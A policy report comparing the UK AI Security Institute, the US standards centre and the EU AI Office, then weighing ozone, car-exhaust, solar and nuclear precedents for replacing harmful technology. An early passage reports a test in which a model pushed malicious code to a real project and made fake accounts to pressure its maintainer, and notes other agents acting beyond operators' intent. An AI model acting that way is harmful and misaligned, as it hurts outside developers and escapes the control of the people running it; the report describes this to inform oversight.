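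The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already cited the five-month doubling time in a statement to Parliament that September about the growing capabilities of AI and the government's response (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

However, Burnham had more than the letter to consider. A cyberattack that apparently involved AI had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. The institute is also part of the government, so it may have known what the prime minister wanted to say. The letter shows that officials can turn test results into a public case for a policy, but Burnham might have proposed much the same policy without it.

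The institute has also caused an incident. Narayan's statement listed it with OpenAI and Anthropic among organisations whose agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. The institute's October 2026 account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes a test in July in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. The institute said no harm resulted. Even a skilled public body can make the kind of mistake it exists to prevent, so outsiders need to be able to check its work.

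### The American centre

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a stronger focus on national security and foreign AI. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

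NIST (2026) listed five priorities for the centre that March. They included spreading American AI through the economy and abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the fifth, secure deployment, is close to the centre's original purpose of finding out whether a model is safe. The centre still tests models, and it takes part in the government's framework for examining them before release.

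CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026, members of Congress asking for more money noted that the $10 million came out of $55 million for NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The $10 million was a maximum, since Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* gives the wording as "up to $10,000,000".

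The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculated that the centre actually had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. The difference comes from a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The 2026 financial year ended in September, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what the centre has now. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027.

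IFP estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to carry out everything in the administration's AI plan would cost $84 million. It calculated the larger figure by listing the centre's tasks, working out how many people each would need and allowing $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people and leaves nothing for computing power. IFP is campaigning for a larger centre, and the evaluation organisations it consulted also have reason to favour more testing, but the $84 million figure is close to what Britain spends, which suggests that the estimate is reasonable.

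Some of the work of testing a model is easy to overlook. A model's performance depends on the software around it, so testers have to try different setups to find the most it can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by trying every answer or failed because the question was faulty. An agency with a small staff can run a standard test and report the score, but it may not know what the score means.

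The release of Anthropic's Mythos model exposed gaps in the US government's AI expertise. According to IFP, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve held an impromptu meeting with bank chiefs. Weeks later, the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to the model, even though Anthropic is an American company and officials had been hearing warnings about such capabilities for over a year.

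### The dispute over the centre's independence

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned that July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The Associated Press found in November that the centre still had no permanent director, although the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had begun to ask why.

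Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) supports their account, relaying an October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

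Critics fear that this arrangement will make technical findings political. If a test showed that an American company's leading model was dangerous, the White House could soften or withhold the result to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in the public interest.

Others think being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which had kept the centre's leaders too far from decisions about AI. This concern is serious, since critics made a similar complaint about the Office of Technology Assessment's slow studies. Evaluators with direct access to decision-makers may have more influence than those whose reports are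 excellent but go unread.

It is hard to judge between these views while the centre publishes nothing. If it still released its results, outsiders could compare them with tests by the British institute or independent organisations and notice if it seemed to be softening its conclusions. The centre stopped publishing before the reported plan to move staff, so the move was not the cause, although Kratsios and Cairncross may already have been involved. Higher status alone would not answer the critics, because a well-funded adviser can also be under pressure to say what the president wants to hear.

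### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, before it had hired all the staff it needed to use them, which was the opposite of the British institute's problem. Published counts of its staff seem inconsistent because they cover different parts of the office.

Before the new powers began, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that over 40 of them were in the AI safety unit, and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The rest of the office includes people who enforce the law and people who promote research and the use of AI.

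Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people worked in two units when enforcement began. One unit handles regulation and compliance, and the other examines how developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The second is presumably the safety unit that Virkkunen described, which would mean that around 40 people work on the risks of advanced models, around 30 on regulation and compliance, and roughly another 70 elsewhere in the office.

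The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027, bringing them to about 110. Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Christoph. Even if everyone in both units worked only on that supervision, the EU would be about 50 people short of the recommendation. The actual gap is larger because the compliance unit has other work. Recent amendments to the AI Act also made the office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large platforms and search engines.

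Nobody knows exactly how many people the job requires. Pour Demain's figure is a recommendation, and a good team of 50 may achieve more than a poor one of 100. But Christoph's comparison with the Commission's Digital Services Act team is useful. That team began with a larger staff and years of experience from competition cases, while the AI Office has to learn how to investigate companies and examine their models at the same time.

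The AI Office can get some outside help. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has become its chief scientific adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to Mythos. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The AI Office therefore has to compete for them with AI companies and other governments.

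| | AI Security Institute, UK | CAISSI, US | AI Office, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | None over companies | None of its own, though its parent department controls exports | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines (since August 2026) |
| Budget | £66 million a year, about $88 million (2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Part of the Commission's budget |
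| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | Budget covers fewer than 30 technical posts | Over 140 in total, over 40 of them on AI safety (before August 2026) |
| Pay | Up to £145,000, except for senior leaders (May 2026) | $195,200 at the top of the ordinary scale (2025), more by special authority | EU staff scales |
| Hiring | From AI companies, universities and intelligence agencies | Federal recruitment, with loans of staff from other agencies possible | Contract posts, about 40 more during 2027 |
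| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary in form, up to 30 days before release (June 2026 order) | Compulsory if the office demands it |
| Publication | Some research public, much of it private | Stopped by August 2026 | Guidelines and a code of practice |
| Independence | Government institute, moving to the prime minister's office (July 2026) | Commerce Department unit, reporting informally to the White House (November 2026) | Part of the Commission |

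### National authorities and shared teams

The AI Office supervises only part of the AI that Europeans use, and national authorities are responsible for most other systems. Researchers who work with these authorities say some of them lack the technical expertise to assess AI. The EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those inside regulated products, so governments have some time to hire.

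Christoph notes that enforcement of European data protection law by 27 national authorities was slow and fragmented, and that critics have accused some governments of giving their authorities too few resources. The same could easily happen with AI. If every member state hired ten engineers to assess AI systems, they would need 270 in total, almost twice the staff of the AI Office.

France has reduced this problem by sharing experts. In 2020 it created PEReN, a central team of data scientists and engineers who help ministries and regulators examine digital platforms. A competition authority can use the team to study an algorithm without employing a full-time specialist. In 2025 France applied the same idea to AI with INESIA, a national institute that links four existing bodies: PEReN, the cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute and a testing laboratory.

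Shared teams suit small regulators that need advanced skills only occasionally. They also give specialists more varied work and colleagues who can check it. But each regulator still needs someone who knows what to ask for and can judge whether the answer matters legally. A shared team may take its knowledge with it when it leaves, a risk the American road-safety regulator took when it borrowed NASA's engineers.

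The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea also belong to an international network that is developing common methods for evaluating AI. This could save each member from inventing the same tests. The network works best when members publish or exchange results, so it is less useful to the others when the American centre is silent about its own.

### Pay and voluntary access

The British and American governments have almost the same limit on ordinary salaries. The British limit of £145,000 was worth about $195,000 in May 2026, and the top of the standard American federal scale that IFP used was $195,200. Both governments can pay some senior people more. AI companies offer several times as much, which limits recruitment, but low pay does not explain why Britain has the larger team. Britain set aside much more money and gave the institute several years to build a reputation, while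 the American centre lost two directors in four months.

The British experience suggests that some able people will accept a large pay cut for interesting work and a chance to influence government. However, an agency that depends on such recruits has to keep the work interesting. It may also lose them when their "tour of duty" ends, just when they have learned how government operates.

Voluntary access has worked better than its critics in 2024 might have expected. Anthropic let the British institute test Mythos immediately, before the EU had any power to require access. Companies benefit because the institute finds faults in their products and may reassure their customers. A legal demand could lead them to hand over only what the law requires.

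But companies decide what voluntary access includes and can withdraw it. Britain may also need American cooperation. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The United States had used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so it could probably prevent a foreign institute from testing a model.

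British ministers have begun to consider legal duties to report serious AI incidents and near misses. The October announcement included plans to examine how companies or operators of essential services could make these reports, possibly under a cybersecurity bill already being discussed. Narayan said the government would legislate wherever necessary. Reporting duties would give officials information about failures in real use, which the institute cannot get by testing models itself, but would not give the institute a right to examine models before release.

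### Hiring from the companies

Governments hire from AI companies because many people with the relevant skills work there. Former employees know which questions a developer would prefer to avoid and which tests a model is likely to pass for the wrong reasons. They also still know people in the field, so they can maintain the fluency that Collins and Evans considered necessary.

Hiring from AI companies makes regulatory capture more likely in at least two ways, even if no one is dishonest. Former employees may share a company's assumptions without noticing, for example that a new model must come out soon and the only question is which safeguards to add. They may also hope to return to the industry, which would give them a reason not to anger a future employer.

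Financial interests are easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, the investor who helped found the British institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times. The sale removed an obvious conflict of interest, but few people could afford to do the same, so a strict rule on shareholdings would exclude some candidates with valuable experience.

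People also move from government to AI companies. In September 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had accepted a job with Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, described the job as a global lobbying role and said that holding both positions was a clear conflict of interest. She asked the government what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts were too serious for Clifford to manage by withdrawing from particular decisions. The AI Security Institute was not involved in the case, but it also handles companies' secrets and employs people those companies would like to hire.

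The institute's test results give no sign that its staff are protecting their former employers. It has found faults in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but companies generally welcome private reports of faults they can fix. A finding that a company disputed, especially one that could keep a model off the market, would be a stronger test of the staff's independence. Publishing more of the institute's work would help outsiders judge, though full details of how to extract an anthrax recipe from a model should remain secret.

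Some of what the AI Security Institute publishes is directly useful for regulation. It estimated that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. A government that restricts access to a dangerous closed model can use these figures to estimate how long it has to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

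### Political control

Both the British and American bodies moved closer to the head of government in 2026. In July, Computer Weekly reported that the AI Security Institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The next month, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that the new director was Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser who had helped to set up the institute. Jade Leung, who had also been the prime minister's AI adviser, gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

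Critics of the American arrangement could therefore make a similar complaint about Britain. The most important difference so far is that the British institute still publishes, and its public letter to Burnham contained an alarming judgement. But it publishes by choice and has no power over companies. It also has little obvious protection from its own government, so a prime minister who disliked its findings might be able to stop the next letter.

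It has survived under three prime ministers from two parties, which is encouraging, but all three wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI safety or security. It has not yet faced a government hostile to its purpose, or budget cuts like those that closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

The AI Office is harder to abolish because companies have legal duties towards it and the AI Act assigns it specific tasks. But the Commission controls its staffing and decides whether to impose fines, so political leaders could weaken it without closing it, for instance by leaving posts empty or holding long discussions with a company instead of opening a formal investigation. A legal duty to publish evaluation results, with exceptions for dangerous details, would make such interference easier to see in all three places.

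### Whether expertise improves decisions

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that more capable public bodies get better results. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (2020), Francesco Decarolis and colleagues studied American federal offices that buy services and construction work. The best offices might also get the easiest contracts, so the economists looked at the effects of certain employees' deaths, which changed an office's competence more or less by chance. They found that greater competence reduced delays, cost overruns and contract renegotiations.

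A delayed building project is much easier to recognise than a poor decision about an AI model. An institute might warn that a model could help hackers, leading the developer to add safeguards. If no attack follows, it is hard to tell whether the warning prevented one or none would have happened anyway. Drug regulation has a similar difficulty, since it is easier to show that extra reviewers sped up the FDA's decisions than that they made them safer.

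Governments could learn more from their own evaluations with little extra work. Before testing a model, officials could write down what they planned to do about it and which results would change their minds, then record what they did afterwards. Over dozens of models, these records would show how often testing changed a decision. To find out whether the changes were for the better, officials would also have to follow the models after release and count both the warnings that proved unnecessary and the dangers the tests missed.

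## How ozone and climate policy replaced harmful technologies

Regulators who understand a technology well may still conclude that it does too much harm in its present form. Society can then give up what the technology provides or find another way to provide it. When scientists learned that the chemicals in refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, companies changed the chemicals and people kept using refrigerators. To deal with smog, governments let people keep their cars but made carmakers clean up the exhaust. Their main response to global warming has been to replace coal, oil and gas with other sources of power. Some people conclude that developers should likewise redesign AI, and that nobody needs to reject it.

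This analogy is persuasive only if replacement solved the earlier problems and if AI resembles refrigerants, cars and power stations in the ways that made replacement possible.

### Lessons that people draw for AI

*An audacious singularity analogy* (Wood, 2025) compares AI developers to people who buy dirty energy. Wood argues that most people buy it because it is cheaper, so asking them to make sacrifices mostly fails and tempts them to look for faults in climate science. Once clean energy costs less, they switch for their own benefit. He thinks AI developers similarly prefer opaque neural networks because these produce more exciting results, and will not pause for the greater good. But they would gladly switch to more transparent AI, without a will of its own, if it could deliver the same benefits. He admits that the comparison is too simple, since powerful interests will resist and the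 line between safe and dangerous designs is hard to draw.

*Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, a February 2025 essay from the company AE Studio, makes a similar case for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its main example is training models on people's judgements of their answers, which researchers developed partly as a safety technique and leading developers now use because it improves their products. AE Studio wants governments to support alignment research with grants and computing credits, much as they supported solar power. One reader asked whether officials could tell real safety work from ordinary product development that companies had relabelled to get the subsidy.

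The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* is more sceptical that safe AI will ever cost less than unsafe AI. Drawing on climate policy, it argues for building organisations and political relationships early, so that they are ready when technical solutions arrive.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* divides environmentalists into those who want less economic activity, those who want abundant energy from other sources, and those who want to make fossil fuels cleaner. It compares AI safety researchers to the third group, since both accept that the technology will be central to the future. It also favors more work on goals such as curing disease directly, without first building a general AI to do it, so the substitute for a dangerous AI in this analogy might not be an AI.

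Other writers focus on climate policy's institutions. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) concludes from carbon markets that an imperfect price on a harm is better than none. It also concludes that governments have two or three years to act before power over AI becomes too concentrated. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong policy, and recommends planning for job losses and investing some of AI's profits in a public fund. In Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons*, three media researchers recommend climate governance as a model for handling uncertain, changing risks. They concede that climate governance has yet to reduce emissions meaningfully, which is a serious weakness in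 a model.

The ozone treaty also appeals to people who want a ban. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, cites the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals as one precedent for halting development. Supporters of redesign and supporters of a ban can both cite the ozone treaty because it contained elements of each.

### Ozone science and DuPont's shelved substitutes

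Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were themselves a safer substitute for several earlier refrigerants because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Chemists working for General Motors patented them as refrigerants around 1930. By the 1970s manufacturers also used them in spray cans and foam and to clean electronics.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift intact into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Because chlorine is a catalyst, a single atom could destroy many molecules of ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts how DuPont, the largest producer, asked officials to wait two or three years while the industry paid for research. DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

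Spray cans were the first products to move away from CFCs. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how American consumers boycotted CFC sprays and the SC Johnson company switched to other propellants in 1975. Nearly all American companies had followed by 1978, when federal agencies banned non-essential sprays containing CFCs. Although the alternatives were cheaper, most of Europe kept using CFCs in sprays, and manufacturers there denied that alternatives were available while selling CFC-free products in the United States. This counts against Wood's expectation that users will switch happily once the cleaner option costs less.

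Refrigerators were harder to change. In Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, argues that early substitutes made regulation politically possible. He points out that DuPont identified a substitute called HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. He rejects the usual story, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed a treaty, and companies invented substitutes only afterward.

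But DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, the Reagan administration did not want more regulation, and customers would not pay extra for substitutes while ordinary CFCs were legal. Pielke is right that a substitute existed before the treaty, but for several years it did not help protect the ozone layer.

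In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. NASA satellites had recorded the loss earlier, but software had marked the readings as errors, according to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026). Existing theory had predicted a gradual decline, so nobody could at first explain the "hole". In 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tried, and that September the company endorsed international limits.

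DuPont also had commercial reasons. Its main CFCs earned little, partly because declining American use of CFC sprays had left the industry with too many factories. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase, since the refrigerant is a small part of the price. However, the substitutes would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

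### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They signed before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole and before industry could supply all the substitutes. In March 1988, after research had linked the hole to chlorine and found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Companies told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were still at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

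The protocol gave countries and companies reasons to cooperate. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, so countries that refused to join risked losing supplies and export markets. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs and agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected that the five American CFC producers would make about $7 billion from the protocol and the resulting shortages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Congress later taxed some of this windfall.

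Jehn (2026) notes that 197 countries have adopted the protocol and that it has cut the substances it covers by almost 100%. Andersen and colleagues estimate that 15% of the former uses moved to other fluorine-based chemicals of the kind DuPont was developing, while the other 85% moved to different methods, stopped leaking the chemicals or disappeared because the products were not essential. All four researchers helped to carry out the protocol or promote its aims, so they may be inclined to favour it, but Maxwell and Briscoe also found that much of the market did not switch to these other chemicals. Electronics companies, for example, cleaned circuit boards with water-based solutions or soldered them in ways that left nothing to clean, so DuPont lost its most profitable remaining CFC business.

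No official in 1987 could have listed all of these solutions. The protocol restricted the harmful chemicals and left thousands of users to decide how to manage without them. Similarly, a government that wants safer AI might do better to prohibit a specific danger than to choose the replacement technology, provided it can define the danger as precisely as chemists can define a CFC.

### Harm from the replacement chemicals

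Some of the first substitutes, called HCFCs, still contained chlorine. They damaged ozone much less than CFCs did, but enough that governments later agreed to phase them out too. HFCs, including DuPont's HFC-134a, contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, HFC-134a traps more than 1,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the protocol's members agreed to cut HFCs by at least 80% by the late 2040s.

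The replacement was still a large improvement. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases themselves, and Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals prevented emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010 alone. That was five to six times the yearly reduction countries had promised under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force.

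The members could deal with HFCs because they had set up a procedure for adding chemicals to the treaty and scientific and technical panels to review new evidence. Even so, they did not decide to phase down HFC-134a until 40 years after DuPont identified it. A safer AI design could also bring unexpected problems, and regulators might have to find them much faster.

### Cars and technology-forcing standards

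Chemical companies had candidate substitutes when they accepted limits on CFCs, but American carmakers had no production-ready solution when Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970. The act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, and set a similar cut in nitrogen oxides for 1976. The penalty was up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules, more than most cars cost. This is the classic example of a technology-forcing standard, a legal requirement that existing products cannot meet, set so that industry will develop products that can.

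The act allowed the EPA to grant a one-year extension if companies had tried in good faith to comply but the technology was not available. Carmakers asked for one in 1972 and the EPA refused. A federal appeals court told the agency to reconsider, reasoning that shutting down much of the car industry by mistake would be worse than accepting another year of dirtier cars. The agency then granted the extension but set interim limits, with stricter ones in California. After more delays, Congress in 1977 postponed the limit on unburned fuel to 1980 and the one on carbon monoxide to 1981. It also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides, and new cars did not have to meet a standard close to the original until the mid-1990s.

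Despite the delays, the law changed cars quickly. Most new American cars in the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, a ceramic or metal structure coated with metals such as platinum. As exhaust passes through, the metals help carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol. By the early 1980s, improved converters also removed nitrogen oxides.

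Congress limited how much pollution could come out of the exhaust pipe without requiring carmakers to use catalytic converters. Honda met the 1975 limits in tests with a different kind of engine that needed no converter. Legislators therefore had to know which gases to limit, but not how to build a cleaner car, and the EPA had to be able to measure those gases. Carmakers could still cheat, as Volkswagen did, but road tests could expose them.

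The delays show a weakness in technology-forcing standards. If companies miss the deadline, the government has to close an industry or back down, and carmakers knew that Congress was unlikely to stop the sale of new cars. The interim limits helped because they were strict enough to get catalytic converters into new cars while the final deadlines slipped. A technology-forcing standard for AI would probably need similar interim limits, since a government that relies on frontier models might hesitate to switch them off.

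Catalytic converters are also a useful comparison because they raise the price of a car without making it faster or more comfortable, and most of the benefit of cleaner air goes to people other than the buyer. AE Studio's argument works for safety measures that customers value, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions. It is less convincing for measures that mainly protect strangers, for example from a cyberattack. For these, the car industry is probably a better guide than solar power. In AI Impacts' terms, the converter belongs with cleaner fossil fuels, since it kept the petrol engine and did not reduce carbon dioxide.

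### Solar power and the fossil fuels that remain

The price of solar panels fell from $100 per watt of capacity in the 1970s to less than $0.30, according to AE Studio's essay. The 2023 essay on lessons from climate change gives a similar figure, a roughly 400-fold drop since 1975.

Governments paid for much of this progress before solar power could compete. The United States bought panels for satellites and funded research after the oil crisis of 1973. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed people who generated solar power a high fixed price for 20 years, and electricity customers paid the extra cost. German demand then encouraged Chinese companies to build large factories, with help from their government. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, says China now makes over 80%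 of the world's panels.

Solar panel prices have fallen by roughly 20% each time total production has doubled. At that rate, cutting the price to a tenth takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in production. Later panels could become cheap only if someone bought the expensive early ones, which most private buyers had no reason to do. If safer AI is to follow the same path, governments or other patient customers may have to spend years buying systems that are worse or more expensive than the leading ones. A new AI design would also lack one of solar's advantages, because customers can easily tell a weaker model from a stronger one, whereas a panel's electricity is identical to a coal plant's.

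Cheap solar power has not yet replaced fossil fuels overall. Fossil fuels still supplied over 80% of the world's energy at the end of 2024, according to a commentary in Project Syndicate. Oil and gas consumption had risen by 14% since 2013, and coal use had reached a record in 2023. Renewable energy was growing quickly, but so was demand, and much of the new supply added to fossil fuels instead of displacing them. Even so, the growth of clean energy has made some of the worst warming scenarios less likely.

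People disagree about why the transition has been slow. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change* argues that the technology already exists, and blames fossil-fuel interests and a lack of political will. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) concludes from the contrast with ozone that targets and timetables will not work, and that governments should support research into profitable substitutes. Neither explanation is complete. Targets without cheap alternatives achieved little under the Kyoto Protocol, but cheap alternatives don't by themselves close existing coal plants that are still profitable. Companies also overlook measures such as insulation that would save them money.

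### How bans contributed to replacement

Replacement and prohibition worked together in most of these cases. Governments banned the sale of cars without pollution controls and nearly all production of CFCs. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, after the government set a deadline for ending coal power. Some climate campaigners want a treaty to stop new coal, oil and gas projects and phase out existing production. At the UN climate summit in 2023, governments agreed to "transition away" from fossil fuels but would not commit to a phase-out.

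Societies kept refrigeration but rejected CFCs, so it is only partly true that they replaced harmful technologies instead of rejecting them. Whether a similar policy for AI would count as redesign or rejection depends on which part of AI is compared to refrigeration and which to CFCs. If a law prohibited the current way of training frontier models but allowed other kinds of AI, the companies that train those models would see it as a ban, while everyone else would see it as a redesign.

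Governments restricted CFCs and car exhaust before substitutes were fully ready, and the restrictions sped up their development. But governments had reason to expect success, because DuPont had already identified promising chemicals and engineers had tested early catalytic converters. If no promising substitute exists, a technology-forcing standard may act as a ban.

### Germany's rejection of nuclear power

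Germany rejected nuclear power outright. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the German government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. The last three shut down in April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if Germany's reactors had stayed open. According to emLab's *Out of phase*, Deschênes's summary of the study, the economists used data on German power plants from 2010 to 2019, including output, prices and emissions. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would run under given market conditions, such as electricity demand. They could then compare the actual electricity system with one in which the closed reactors were still running.

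Coal power and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of this coming from about 1,100 deaths a year due to air pollution. The published version lowers the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with deaths still making up most of it. The economists conclude that the phase-out would be worthwhile only if a nuclear accident were much more likely or more costly than the evidence suggests.

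Defenders of the phase-out reply that it cannot be separated from Germany's support for renewable energy. In 2000, the same coalition of Social Democrats and Greens introduced the solar subsidies and negotiated the first agreement to close the reactors. If opposition to nuclear power helped win support for the subsidies, some of the credit for cheap solar panels belongs to the phase-out. A model that predicts how plants run under given market conditions does not capture this effect. The reply is plausible, but it is a better defence of the policy in 2000 than of the closures in 2011, when the subsidies were well established.

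Another reply is that the extra pollution came from Germany's choice to keep burning coal. By 2024 renewable sources supplied more than half of its electricity, and coal power had fallen to its lowest level in decades, so the harm from the phase-out was partly temporary. But the harm would have been smaller if Germany had closed coal plants first, so this reply partly answers the economists but also supports their main point.

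Critics can also question attempts to put a price on a rare catastrophe. Estimates of accident risk are based on a few severe accidents, and people may reasonably want to avoid a disaster more strongly than its average cost implies. This objection is stronger for frontier AI, which lacks the decades of operating history that nuclear power has.

The German study suggests that the harm done by refusing a technology depends on what people use instead. A hospital that rejects an AI system for reading scans may rely on excellent radiologists or leave patients waiting for months. If a government keeps a model with strong safeguards off the market, some users may turn to a downloadable model with fewer safeguards. Anyone who proposes to refuse AI needs to estimate these effects as well as the harm the AI would do.

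### Which conditions for replacement AI meets

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement about the risk, identifiable alternatives and help for countries that would otherwise lose out. Maxwell and Briscoe add that a few large producers expected to profit and that the costs were spread thinly among users. The histories of ozone, cars and power suggest five conditions that make replacement easier:

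| Condition | CFCs | Car exhaust | Fossil-fuel power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Yes, ozone loss | Yes, pollution per mile | Yes, emissions and warming | For some harms, but not for catastrophic risk |
| Identifiable cause | Chlorine | A few exhaust gases | Mainly carbon in the fuel | Often unclear |
| Workable substitute | Known for many uses | Developed under deadlines | Cheap for much electricity, harder for steel and aviation | None yet proven at the frontier |
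| Few producers | Fewer than six major ones | A few large carmakers | Many producers and users | A small group, growing through downloadable models |
| Verification | Air samples and trade records | Laboratory and road tests | Fuel records and satellites | Limited |

AI most clearly meets the condition of having few producers. A rule covering a handful of developers would reach most frontier AI, while climate policy has to change the behaviour of billions of people. But DuPont accepted restrictions because it expected to sell the replacement, whereas leading AI companies have built their businesses on the present kind of model, and a safer design might help a competitor. Regulators could look for a company in DuPont's position, with a safer product that would sell better if the law held its rivals to the same standard. They would also have to check that the product was safer.

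Measuring AI is a greater problem. Congress could demand a 90% cut in carbon monoxide because engineers could measure the gas. According to the 2023 essay, global warming is objectively measurable, unlike AI's capabilities and especially its risks. A legislature could still set numerical limits for particular failures, such as how often a model gives testers a weapon recipe when they ask for one. Such limits might force developers to reduce those failures, but not dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

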